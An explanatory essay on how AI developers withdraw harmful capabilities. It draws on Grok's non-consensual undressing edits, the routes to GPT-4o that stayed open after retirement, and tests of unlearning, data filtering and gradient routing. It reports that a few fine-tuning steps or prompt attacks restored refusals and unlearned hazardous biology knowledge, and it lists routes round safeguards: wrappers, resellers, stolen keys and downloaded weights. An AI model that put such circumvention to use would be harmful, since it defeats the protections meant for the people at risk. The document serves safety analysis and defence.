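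In early February a reporter at The Verge found that Grok would still undress him in photos he uploaded. It did this for free in the Grok app, on the website (without an account) and through the chatbot inside X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. Grok may by then have been stricter about women, but tests using only pictures of women would have missed the problem.

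All this makes it very unlikely that xAI had removed the capability. In the same week that Grok's public account stopped making these pictures, xAI's own website made more explicit ones. The account and the website may have used different versions of an image model, and xAI may have retrained one of them. But xAI did not claim to have done so, and the other version would still have had the capability.

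### What ending the public replies changed

Tools for making sexual deepfakes existed long before Grok's edit button. Experts on online harassment told the Times that Grok stood out for its scale and because it worked in public. Fortune (2026) described X as a built-in distribution system for Grok's images.

Suppose a woman posts a picture of herself at a friend's wedding. In early January, a stranger could reply with a one-sentence request, and Grok's account would post the altered picture in her thread, where her friends and colleagues could see it. The stranger never had to handle the picture, and anyone who read the exchange could see how to do the same to someone else.

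After 14 January, the stranger would have to save her photograph, upload it to Grok's website, save the result and post it from a personal account. These steps aren't difficult, but they take more effort than typing a sentence. The stranger also has to decide to publish the picture, and X can then remove it and punish the stranger, as with any other post. Presumably some people would not bother, and others would make the picture but keep it to themselves.

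The block of 14 January came close to containing one hazard, Grok's own account publishing undressed pictures of people beneath their posts, though some pictures of people in leotards and towels still appeared. The undressed pictures published this way were perhaps the worst part of the episode for the people in them, and X greatly reduced their number within a week of first acting, without waiting for a retrained model.

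If the hazard is that xAI's software makes sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, X only reduced exposure to it. A picture that stays on a stranger's phone does less harm than one in a public thread, but it can still do harm, for example if the stranger later sends it to the employer of the person it shows. AI Forensics argues that making such an image should be an offence even if nobody distributes it widely.

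Ending the replies also made the images Grok still produced harder to count. Outsiders could estimate the number of images in January because Grok posted them publicly on X. Images made in the app or on the website are private unless someone shares them, so outsiders do not know how many Grok went on producing there, or how many X users switched to the app or website.

### The API and later changes

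xAI had sold image generation to developers since March 2025. Cyber Daily's *xAI adds new image generation capabilities in API* (2025) describes a single model that made up to ten images from a written prompt, at seven US cents each, with no control over size or style. It seems not to have edited photographs, so it was a poor route to this particular harm.

On 28 January 2026, two weeks after X announced its blocks, xAI launched the *Grok Imagine API* (2026), which could turn still pictures into video and edit existing videos. Developers could also get it through other companies' platforms. By May, xAI's documentation page *Image Overview* described an API that could alter a supplied photograph according to written instructions and combine up to three pictures in one edit. The limits it listed included a maximum of ten images per request and a "content policy review", but nothing like ByteDance's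 liveness check.

There seems to be no published test of how well the review stops sexualised edits. The review may be stricter than the Grok website was in January. The same weakness could arise in other companies' products. Three teenagers in Tennessee have sued xAI, alleging that its model powered an app used to make explicit images of them (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*).

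X also went back to promoting image editing, and in April it added a photo editor in which users type the change they want and Grok makes it. Engadget's *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now* (2026) described the January limits as still applying to Grok's pictures of real people in suggestive clothing. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, WIRED found highly sexualised pictures of famous women among the public creations on Grok's website in June, and xAI took down the links. Removing the links hid those pictures but did not prevent Grok from making more.

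xAI's *Release Notes* for August and September show that it was still developing image editing for API customers. In August it changed the default quality setting for edits in a newer model, Grok Imagine Image 2.0. In September it announced that it would retire one of its older image models on 2 November and send that model's requests to the newer one. Customers would not have to change their software.

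## Through which other routes can a suspended capability be reached?

Grok users could edit images through public replies, an edit button, a tab, an app, a website and an API, and xAI or X ran nearly all of these. Other models are harder to withdraw because cloud companies may sell access to them, smaller firms may build apps on them, and people can run copies on their own computers if the developer has published the weights. Routes that the developer controls less generally take longer to close and have fewer of the original product's safeguards.

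### GPT-4o after it left ChatGPT

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is a useful case because the closing dates are public. It shows how a model can stay available after OpenAI removes it from its main app. Because the retirement was a product decision, it doesn't show how fast OpenAI would act in an emergency.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with no changes to the API for the time being. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this at roughly 100,000 people, many of them very attached to the model. OpenAI had also withdrawn it in August 2025, but restored it to paying users within days after users objected.

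| Route to GPT-4o | Announced closing date | Who sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT chats | 13 February 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's API, chat variant | 16 February 2026 | OpenAI |
| Custom GPTs of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's Azure cloud, May 2024 version | 1 October 2026 | Microsoft |
| OpenAI's API, May 2024 version | 23 October 2026 | OpenAI |
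| OpenAI's API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 January 2027 | OpenAI |
| Azure, customers' fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version | 31 March 2027 | Microsoft |

The last date is more than thirteen months after the first.

A company can usually close its own apps within a day because they depend on servers it controls. It can still miss a route inside its own product. After OpenAI suspended ChatGPT's browser in 2023, for example, plugins could still reach web pages. OpenAI deliberately left a route open when it retired GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept the model for seven more weeks inside Custom GPTs, their tailored versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's voice and image features continued unchanged because they are different models, although they use a base model similar to GPT-4o's.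 If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o because of a fault in its base model, it would have had to check those features too.

OpenAI could presumably switch off a model in its API just as quickly, but that would break software its customers have built. It therefore promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and perhaps only two weeks for previews, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". OpenAI gave three months' notice for the last two versions of GPT-4o, and a customer complained on its forum that this was less than the required notice.

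Several of ChatGPT's protections do not apply in the API. ChatGPT's system prompt is part of the app, and API customers write their own. OpenAI has introduced age prediction in ChatGPT to identify users under 18, but a teenager using another company's app built on the API does not go through that check. These apps also lack ChatGPT's account records, so OpenAI may not notice when someone it has banned from ChatGPT uses the same model through one of them. OpenAI can still apply any filter that runs on its own servers.

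People who went back to GPT-4o also lost protections OpenAI had added to newer models. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions guardrails meant to detect possible health problems and to discourage the kind of relationship some users had formed with GPT-4o.

### Cloud resellers

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure and retires them on its own schedule. Patel (2026), a customer worried about a live product, asked about this on Microsoft's forum and learned that ChatGPT's retirement date did not apply to Azure.

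Microsoft planned to retire the May 2024 version of GPT-4o three weeks before OpenAI removed it from its API, but it will let customers run fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version for eleven weeks after OpenAI shuts that version down. Microsoft also advertised that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o, and invited customers to bring their training data over. A reseller can therefore have a commercial reason to keep a model available while its developer is withdrawing it.

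In an emergency, OpenAI would probably ask Microsoft to stop offering the capability through Azure. How quickly Microsoft did so would depend on the companies' contract and on Microsoft's judgement. Until then, Azure customers could still use the capability, subject to Microsoft's accounts and filters but none of the protections built into ChatGPT.

Even a single company may have different shutdown schedules for the same model on different services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's developer forum, a user noted that Google listed no shutdown date for the model on one of its API services and 20 October 2026 on the other. The user could not tell whether the difference was a policy or a documentation error.

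### Wrappers

When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, Willison predicted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that some users might move to third-party chat apps that use the API. At least one such app, gpt4oll, now caters to them, offering GPT-4o "through the official API" along with web search, file uploads and saved conversations. It is a wrapper around the API, although its makers advertise it as "not a wrapper".

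When someone types a question into a wrapper, the wrapper adds its own instructions, sends everything to the developer under its own account, and displays the reply. The developer therefore deals with one customer, however many people use the app. Under the May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the information that Google collects about such a customer includes account details, billing history and the number of tokens in each prompt. The prompts also pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can filter them. But unless the wrapper passes on more information, the developer generally can't tell which prompts came from the same person or how old that person is.

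A developer can cut off a wrapper by closing its account, but this also stops everyone who was using it harmlessly. The developer needs the wrapper owner's help to block a single abusive user. The owner may also be able to reconnect the app through a cloud reseller that offers the same model. The Tennessee teenagers' lawsuit against xAI is about an alleged wrapper.

Safeguards are most likely to cover a reseller's customers if the developer applies them itself. For example, ByteDance's liveness check also covers people who use Seedance through the reseller APIYI. They would not have encountered the check if ByteDance had built it only into its own apps.

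People also use stolen passwords and API keys to reach hosted models, in which case the account records point to the wrong person.

### Older versions

Developers often fix a fault by releasing a new version, which doesn't help people still using the old one. It can also be hard to tell which version a route leads to. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI would remove the chat variant of GPT-4o from the API on 16 February, three days after GPT-4o was removed from ChatGPT. The main text versions still available in the API were from May, August and November 2024.

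OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o during 2025, so people who returned to "GPT-4o" through the API that spring were probably using older weights than the ones they missed. Those weights also predated the April 2025 update that made the model flatter its users, so a company looking for that fault would not have found it in these versions, despite the shared name. A company can also repair the latest version but leave the fault in an older one that customers can still select.

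OpenAI shuts down an old model version by refusing requests for it. It was due to do this to seventeen model identifiers, including the first GPT-4o, on 23 October 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). OpenAI defines a shutdown as the end of access through the standard API, and some developers may be able to keep using a model after the shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

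Google has restricted access to models in two other ways. On 8 October 2026 it began sending all requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers' software kept working, so Google did not have to wait for anyone to rewrite it. Redirecting requests like this would suit a safety suspension well if the newer model lacked the fault. In September, to save capacity, Google had limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. In a safety suspension, that limit would keep out new users but still admit anyone who had already been misusing the model.

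Some of GPT-4o's admirers tried to stop depending on OpenAI's schedule for withdrawing it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that they were setting up their own versions at home and using GPT-4o through the API to train them. The result is a different model that imitates GPT-4o's manner, probably with much less ability, but OpenAI cannot turn it off.

Others wanted the original model. In October 2026, a campaigner known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, but not the training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI could then stop running GPT-4o, but it could never withdraw the model again.

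### VibeVoice and downloaded copies

Microsoft tried to withdraw a published model in 2025. On 25 August it released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers. On 5 September it removed the speech code from its public repository because people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). Microsoft did not describe the misuse, but it lists fake audio for impersonation and fraud among the risks.

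Microsoft took down the code and now lists the online demonstration as disabled, but in May 2026 its page still linked to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter speech model. The weights need software to run, so removing the code would have stopped some beginners, but not anyone who had copied it during those eleven days or got it from someone who had. A capable programmer could also write a replacement using Microsoft's technical report, which was still available.

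With a downloaded model, the surrounding software is the easiest part for users to replace. They can leave out the system prompt, the filters and any check on whose voice they are copying, and nobody keeps a record of what they generate. Google, by contrast, included "consent verification" when it introduced voice replication in its API in September 2026, and can require it because every request has to reach its servers.

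Microsoft could delete the remaining link to the weights in minutes. That would mean fewer new copies but leave existing ones untouched, and Microsoft cannot know how many there are. Withdrawing VibeVoice therefore reduced exposure, perhaps usefully among casual users, but did not contain the hazard.

### An inventory for Gemma 3

Google faced the same difficulty with Gemma, its family of open-weight models, though it chose to keep more of the routes open. In *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, US senator Blackburn (2025) describes how Gemma invented an accusation of sexual misconduct when asked about her. It supplied links to supposed news stories, but they led to error pages and unrelated articles.

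According to VentureBeat's *Developers beware*, Google announced on 31 October 2025 that it was removing Gemma 3 from AI Studio, its website for trying out models and building apps, "to prevent confusion". Google kept the model available through its API. It said that it had never meant Gemma for consumers and had seen reports of non-developers asking it factual questions. AI Studio's users had to declare that they were developers, according to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*, but this evidently did not keep everyone else out.

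Google's reasoning has some merit, since a developer testing a small model should expect it to make things up. But developers use the API to build products for the public. If one had built a question-answering app on Gemma 3, the app's users could still have received the same invented accusation, with even less warning than people got in AI Studio.

Google later removed Gemma 3 from the API, apparently for unrelated reasons. On 2 April 2026 it launched Gemma 4 in both the API and AI Studio, returning the family to the website after five months. There seems to be no published test of whether Gemma 4 invents fewer accusations. Soon afterwards, users reported emails from Google announcing the end of Gemma 3 in the API. One user, in *Question regarding Gemma 4 E2B and E4B endpoints*, gave the deadline for moving to Gemma 4 as 30 April, and another complained in *Gemma 3 discontinued* about having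 less than a month to adapt a chat app. In a third thread, *Gemma 3 API not working*, users reported that requests for Gemma 3 now produced an error, and one posted a list of available models in which Gemma 4 was the only Gemma version. Judging by the other models on the list, this was in May.

Google's own servers stopped offering Gemma 3 about six months after its removal from AI Studio, but the weights were still available. In August 2026, Google's *Gemma 3 model card* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offered the 27-billion-parameter version to anyone who logged in and accepted a licence, with immediate approval. A compressed version runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the *gemma-3-27b* page of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, shows 171,500 downloads.

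Companies can also run the weights on their own servers and sell access, as Inference.net was advertising in September 2026 in *Gemma 3 27B*. LLM Gateway's *Gemma 3 27B* lists another host, Nebius AI, as deactivated since 30 April, the date given in Google's emails. That may be a coincidence, because a company with its own copy does not need Google's servers.

Google has some legal control over these copies. The *Gemma Terms of Use* reserves a right to restrict use that breaks its rules, "remotely or otherwise", and anyone whose licence Google terminates must delete every copy. Google could enforce this against a company that hosts the model openly, but it would struggle against a private person because it has no obvious way to reach a file on someone's laptop. The terms allow termination only for a breach, so Google could not use them to recall a faulty Gemma 3 from people who had followed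 the rules. Google gave up this limited control for Gemma 4 by choosing Apache 2.0, a standard licence that does not restrict what people use the model for.

By the time Gemma 4 appeared, people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants, according to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026). Many of those downloads must be repeats, and the figures cover the whole Gemma family, but they suggest that a recall could achieve little.

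The inventory below covers Gemma 3 only, shortly after Google removed it from AI Studio and again about ten months later.

| Route to Gemma 3 | November 2025 | September 2026 | Who controls it | Safeguards present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Studio | Closed | Closed | Google | Before closure, an account and a declaration that the user was a developer |
| Google's API | Open | Closed | Google | Before closure, customer accounts that Google could cut off |
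| Other companies' servers | Probably open | Open at one host or more | Each host | The host's accounts, and filters if the host adds them |
| Wrappers built on any of these servers | Unknown | Unknown | The wrapper's maker and its supplier | Whatever the maker or supplier adds |
| New downloads from Hugging Face | Open | Open | Google and Hugging Face | A login and acceptance of the licence |
| Copies and variants that people already have | Open | Open | Whoever has the copy | The licence terms, and whatever caution remains in the weights |

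## Can the capability be taken out of the weights instead?

Google cannot change a copy of Gemma 3 on someone's laptop, so the only protection left there is what Google trained into the weights before publishing them. Developers of closed models also have a reason to change the weights, because the change applies wherever the new weights are used, including through wrappers and reseller accounts that a developer might overlook.

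### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Suppose a developer worries that a model knows how to make a virus more dangerous. The developer can train the model to refuse questions about this, train it to forget the virology, or build a model that never learns it.

In refusal training, the developer shows the finished model many requests for dangerous help, each paired with a refusal, and adjusts the weights until refusing is the most likely response. This mainly changes what the model tends to do, because the training doesn't penalise it for knowing the answer, and the change can be easy to undo. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers overcame GPT-3.5's refusals by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. Che's team also tested eight versions of a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B, that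 other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. All were vulnerable to changes in their weights or internal activity.

Unlearning is also further training of a finished model, but it aims to remove the knowledge itself. The developer collects texts about dangerous virology and adjusts the weights so that the model does badly on them and as well as before on everything else. If this worked perfectly, a user who got past the model's refusals with a jailbreak still couldn't get the knowledge, because the model would no longer have it.

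In data filtering, the developer removes the virology texts from the enormous collection of text that a model learns from during pretraining, the long first stage of training. Those texts never influence the weights, but the developer has to remove them before the model exists.

### How one unlearning method works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. The test's 4,157 multiple-choice questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security. Experts wrote them to be close to dangerous knowledge without giving it away. The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), was among the best available in 2024. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

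RMU changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and collects two sets of texts, one hazardous and one ordinary. For biology, the hazardous texts were research papers and the ordinary ones came from Wikipedia. The developer also picks one layer and a random direction *u*, which stays fixed throughout.

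Let *M*(*t*) be the original model's activations at that layer when it reads token *t*, and let *M′*(*t*) be those of the model in training. On hazardous text, training minimises

forget loss = average of ‖*M′*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

where *c* is a large number. This pushes the activations towards the same large, meaningless list of numbers whatever the text says, and later layers then have difficulty using them. On ordinary text, training minimises

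retain loss = average of ‖*M′*(*t*) − *M*(*t*)‖²

which keeps the activations close to what they were. The full objective combines the two:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

A larger α protects general ability more but weakens the unlearning. Li and colleagues needed to update only three layers of the network.

RMU cut the open-weight model Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, with guessing expected to score 25%. By the retained-share formula used earlier for tools, the model kept only 16% of its performance above chance. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. However, RMU also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

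Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the answers from the model's activations, but these did only slightly better than guessing. In a small trial of CUT, an earlier version of the method, an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. The Center for AI Safety writes on its web page about the work, *The WMDP Benchmark*, that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether."

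RMU's training objective gives some reason to doubt this, because it rewards scrambled activations at one layer and does not require the facts to be gone from the rest of the network. Zephyr's low score may be another reason. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model that had lost its biology knowledge but could still take tests might score well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Zephyr's 31% suggests that RMU disrupted the model's handling of the questions, which is different from removing its knowledge of the answers. The title of an analysis on the forum LessWrong, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, states a similar conclusion.

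### Testing whether the knowledge was deleted or hidden

One way to test whether knowledge has been removed from a model's weights is to train the model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns. If it does, it may have still been in the weights, or the extra training may have supplied it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) checked whether facts a model had supposedly unlearned were still in its weights. They retrained the model on some of the forgotten facts and tested it on others that could not be worked out from the first group. For example, the year of one historical event does not reveal the year of an unrelated one. If retraining on the first event's year also restores the second's, the second must have been in the weights all along.

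They also give an exact definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question that cannot be guessed, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the weights after the original training, and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, if history had been different and the right answer were 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so the retraining test serves as an approximation.

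Deeb and Roger applied RMU and two other methods to Llama 3 8B. One of the others pushes the model away from the correct text, and the other trains it on wrong answers. They divided each collection of facts into five groups of 157, retrained the model on four of the groups and tested it on the fifth. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

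For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, and the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other subjects during unlearning. The recovery rate is not adjusted for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, an 88% recovery would mean a score of about 62%. The model would then have 81% of its original performance above chance, which is still most of the knowledge.

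Stronger unlearning did not help much. Deeb and Roger used RMU, an unlearning method, to make a model forget a set of dates. They increased the method's strength until the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep had dropped to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the dates.

Facts learned during fine-tuning were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught the model randomly generated birthdays and then unlearned them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays could reach 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so those two methods may have left little of the information. This is mildly encouraging for the plumbing firm, whose model learned the customers' addresses in fine-tuning, though the result comes from a single set of invented facts.

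A low recovery rate would not prove removal. A future method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to imitate this by training a model to hide certain birthdays but keep others of the same kind. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. They then tried to recover it with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations. The table gives scores on the biology questions for four of the methods. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives each model's score above chance after the most effective attack on its weights or activations, as a share of the original model's score above chance.

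| Version of the model | Before any attack | Best attack through prompts | Best attack on the model itself | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with no unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 100% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 100% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 89% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 24% |

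All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Some of the recovery may be ordinary test-taking skill, but scores of 66% and 71% are far above the 46% achieved by picking the longest answer. The models probably didn't learn this much biology from the examples in one step, though they could have learned a little.

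Tamper attack resistance held up best, but it badly damaged the model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the model's score dropped from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2.

Prompt-based attacks recovered much less. Unlearning may therefore give real protection to a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune them, provided nobody finds a better prompt. For a downloaded model, the protection lasts only until someone trains it further. That person need not intend harm. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that a method closely related to representation rerouting quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

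### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested filtering by training several models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of terms that another model extracted from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The second stage is a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which checks the remaining documents and rejects those it scores as hazardous. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

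For the stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the list caught. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, including many harmless ones. For the weaker version, the team used the classifier in the final phase and removed about half as many documents there.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test, in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives. The team found no noticeable loss on general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, though they warn that removing so much text could have effects these tests don't detect.

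Filtering held up better than unlearning when the team tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia also left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. They were weak only against attacks on their activations, which worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version. The team suspects that these attacks taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

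This meets a reasonable standard for calling a capability absent, though not the strictest possible one. The team points out that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. The larger obstacle may be obtaining good hazardous texts to train on. The models were also weak by current standards, and even the unfiltered one got only about half of the original biology questions right. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from related ones, which this experiment could not show.

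In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filtering on models of different sizes, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing individual tokens, which could cut one medical sentence from a history article and keep the rest. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, but frontier models are far larger than any of these.

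A common objection to filtering is that a model may need to understand a danger to recognise it and refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions, and the filtered models learned to refuse better than the unfiltered one. However, earlier researchers found that models that had seen less toxic language could be harder to train to respond safely to it.

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading AI companies filter their training data to some extent. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies that had mentioned filtering did not explain precisely what they removed or how they judged the results. Customers therefore had little basis for assuming that a particular model lacked a certain kind of knowledge.

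### What a search tool can put back

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone else supplies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with another model's help. They gave models only the question in a closed-book test, and added a summary of the research paper that contained the answer in an open-book test. The filtered models did well on the open-book test because filtering had removed facts about viruses but not the ability to read a scientific paper.

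Switching off search therefore matters more for a filtered model than for an ordinary one. Suppose, for illustration, that both models answer 70% of a set of hazardous questions correctly when they can search the web, and that guessing would score 25%. Without search, the ordinary model still scores 65% from memory, and the filtered model scores 30%. Their retained shares are

ordinary model: (65 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 0.89

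filtered model: (30 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 0.11

Suspending search barely reduces the hazard if the model learned the dangerous information in training, but removes most of it if the model has to look that information up. A company that filters the information out of its training data may lose much of the benefit if it then gives the model an unrestricted browser.

A model arguably adds little when people can easily find the information online themselves, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues also argue. This is persuasive for a single fact on a public page, but less so when an agent can find, compare and combine hundreds of technical papers for someone who could not understand them. A user could still paste in a paper, but would have to know which one to look for.

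A model's dependence on outside text could also be useful. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that a company could keep hazardous knowledge in a database and connect the model to it only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. A feature switch would then control most of the information available to the model on the subject.

Adding an unlearning method can help with the open-book problem. The team applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text, to a filtered model, and the model then did poorly even when given the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the hazardous text.

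### Keeping a skill in separable weights

Filtering leaves a company with one model that lacks the hazardous knowledge, so legitimate researchers can't use it for that knowledge either. Another approach is to let the model learn the hazardous material but confine what it learns to a known part of the network, which the company can later delete or disable.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train a model so that a capability can later be removed from its weights. In normal training, each piece of text can change every weight in the network. In gradient routing, the developer blocks some of these changes according to the text's label. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on children's stories and directed what it learned from stories about forests and trees mainly into a set of extra neurons. Deleting those neurons removed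 much of the model's ability to continue such stories.

Gradient routing's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. If a filter overlooks a document, the model learns from it normally. With gradient routing, an overlooked document tends to use, and therefore change, the same neurons as the labelled ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the designated weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

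They also trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and confined biology to a small part of each layer. They measured how much further training it took to restore the biology to the level of an unfiltered model:

| How they removed biology | Training steps to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
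| Confining biology to separate weights and deleting them | 350 |

Separate weights gave about the same protection as the stricter filter, and the model kept more of its knowledge of chemistry and medicine. But training needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, turned this into something close to a product feature. Their method, GRAM, adds several small modules to each layer beside the main one. If *h* is what enters the layer, the output is roughly

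core(*h*) + *m*₁ · virology(*h*) + *m*₂ · cybersecurity(*h*) + …

Each *m* is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. Training on virology papers always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. After training, the company can switch any module off for any user without changing any weights. In the main experiment with real texts, a model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

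With a module turned off, the model performed much like one trained on filtered data, and this held as Roland and colleagues scaled the method from 50 million to 5 billion weights. One training run produced five versions of the model, each with different knowledge, using about a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. The versions resisted retraining about as well as filtered models did, but this test used only around half a million tokens, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*.

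The effect of a GRAM switch depends on who has the modules. If the company publishes the model without its virology module, it comes close to removing the capability from the published copies. If it only switches the module off on its own servers, anyone who steals the complete model or gets into an account with the module enabled can still get the knowledge.

### Why facts are easier to remove than broad skills

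Most of these experiments removed knowledge of a subject, such as virology or medicine. A fact like the effect of a particular mutation appears in relatively few documents, so a developer can find most of them and leave them out of the training data, and the fact can rarely be inferred from other documents.

A model learns a broad skill from almost all of its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, and it still learned some basic French from the few scraps quoted in them. To remove coding, a developer would have to remove programs, manuals, forum posts and perhaps some mathematics, and the model would lose much of what its customers want. GRAM could isolate Lisp because Lisp is a single rare language, and the core model still learned to program in others.

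Even perfect filtering does little when a topic depends mostly on general ability. In one experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues removed every story about a deadline or time limit from the training data. The model still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training, because it had learned about children, clocks and plots from the other stories.

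Broad skills are also harder to test. Deeb and Roger's method needs facts that are independent of each other, so that retraining on some reveals nothing about the rest. They say it would be hard to divide coding this way, because training on one programming task improves a model's performance on others. If an "unlearned" coding model improved after retraining, it would be hard to tell whether it had recovered the old skill or learned it again.

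O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that the same division explains why filtering works for biology but much less well for toxic language. Abuse takes no precise knowledge, so a model can assemble it from ordinary words.

Grok's ability to make pictures of undressed people probably belongs with the broad skills. An image model has to combine bodies, skin, clothing and the likeness of a person in a photograph, which it also does for holiday pictures and clothes advertising. Filtering explicit images out of xAI's training data would probably make fully nude pictures rarer or less realistic, but many of the pictures that caused the outcry showed people in bikinis. The harm also depended on whether the person had agreed, which the pixels of a training image do not show, so a consent check like ByteDance's has to be outside the weights.

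### Why a switch is still faster

A company can turn off a tool or add a line to a system prompt within minutes. To change the weights, it has to collect examples of what it wants to remove, train the model, check that nothing else has broken and move every product to the new version. Returning to an earlier model is quicker, but OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o still took about a day, even though the old version was ready to use.

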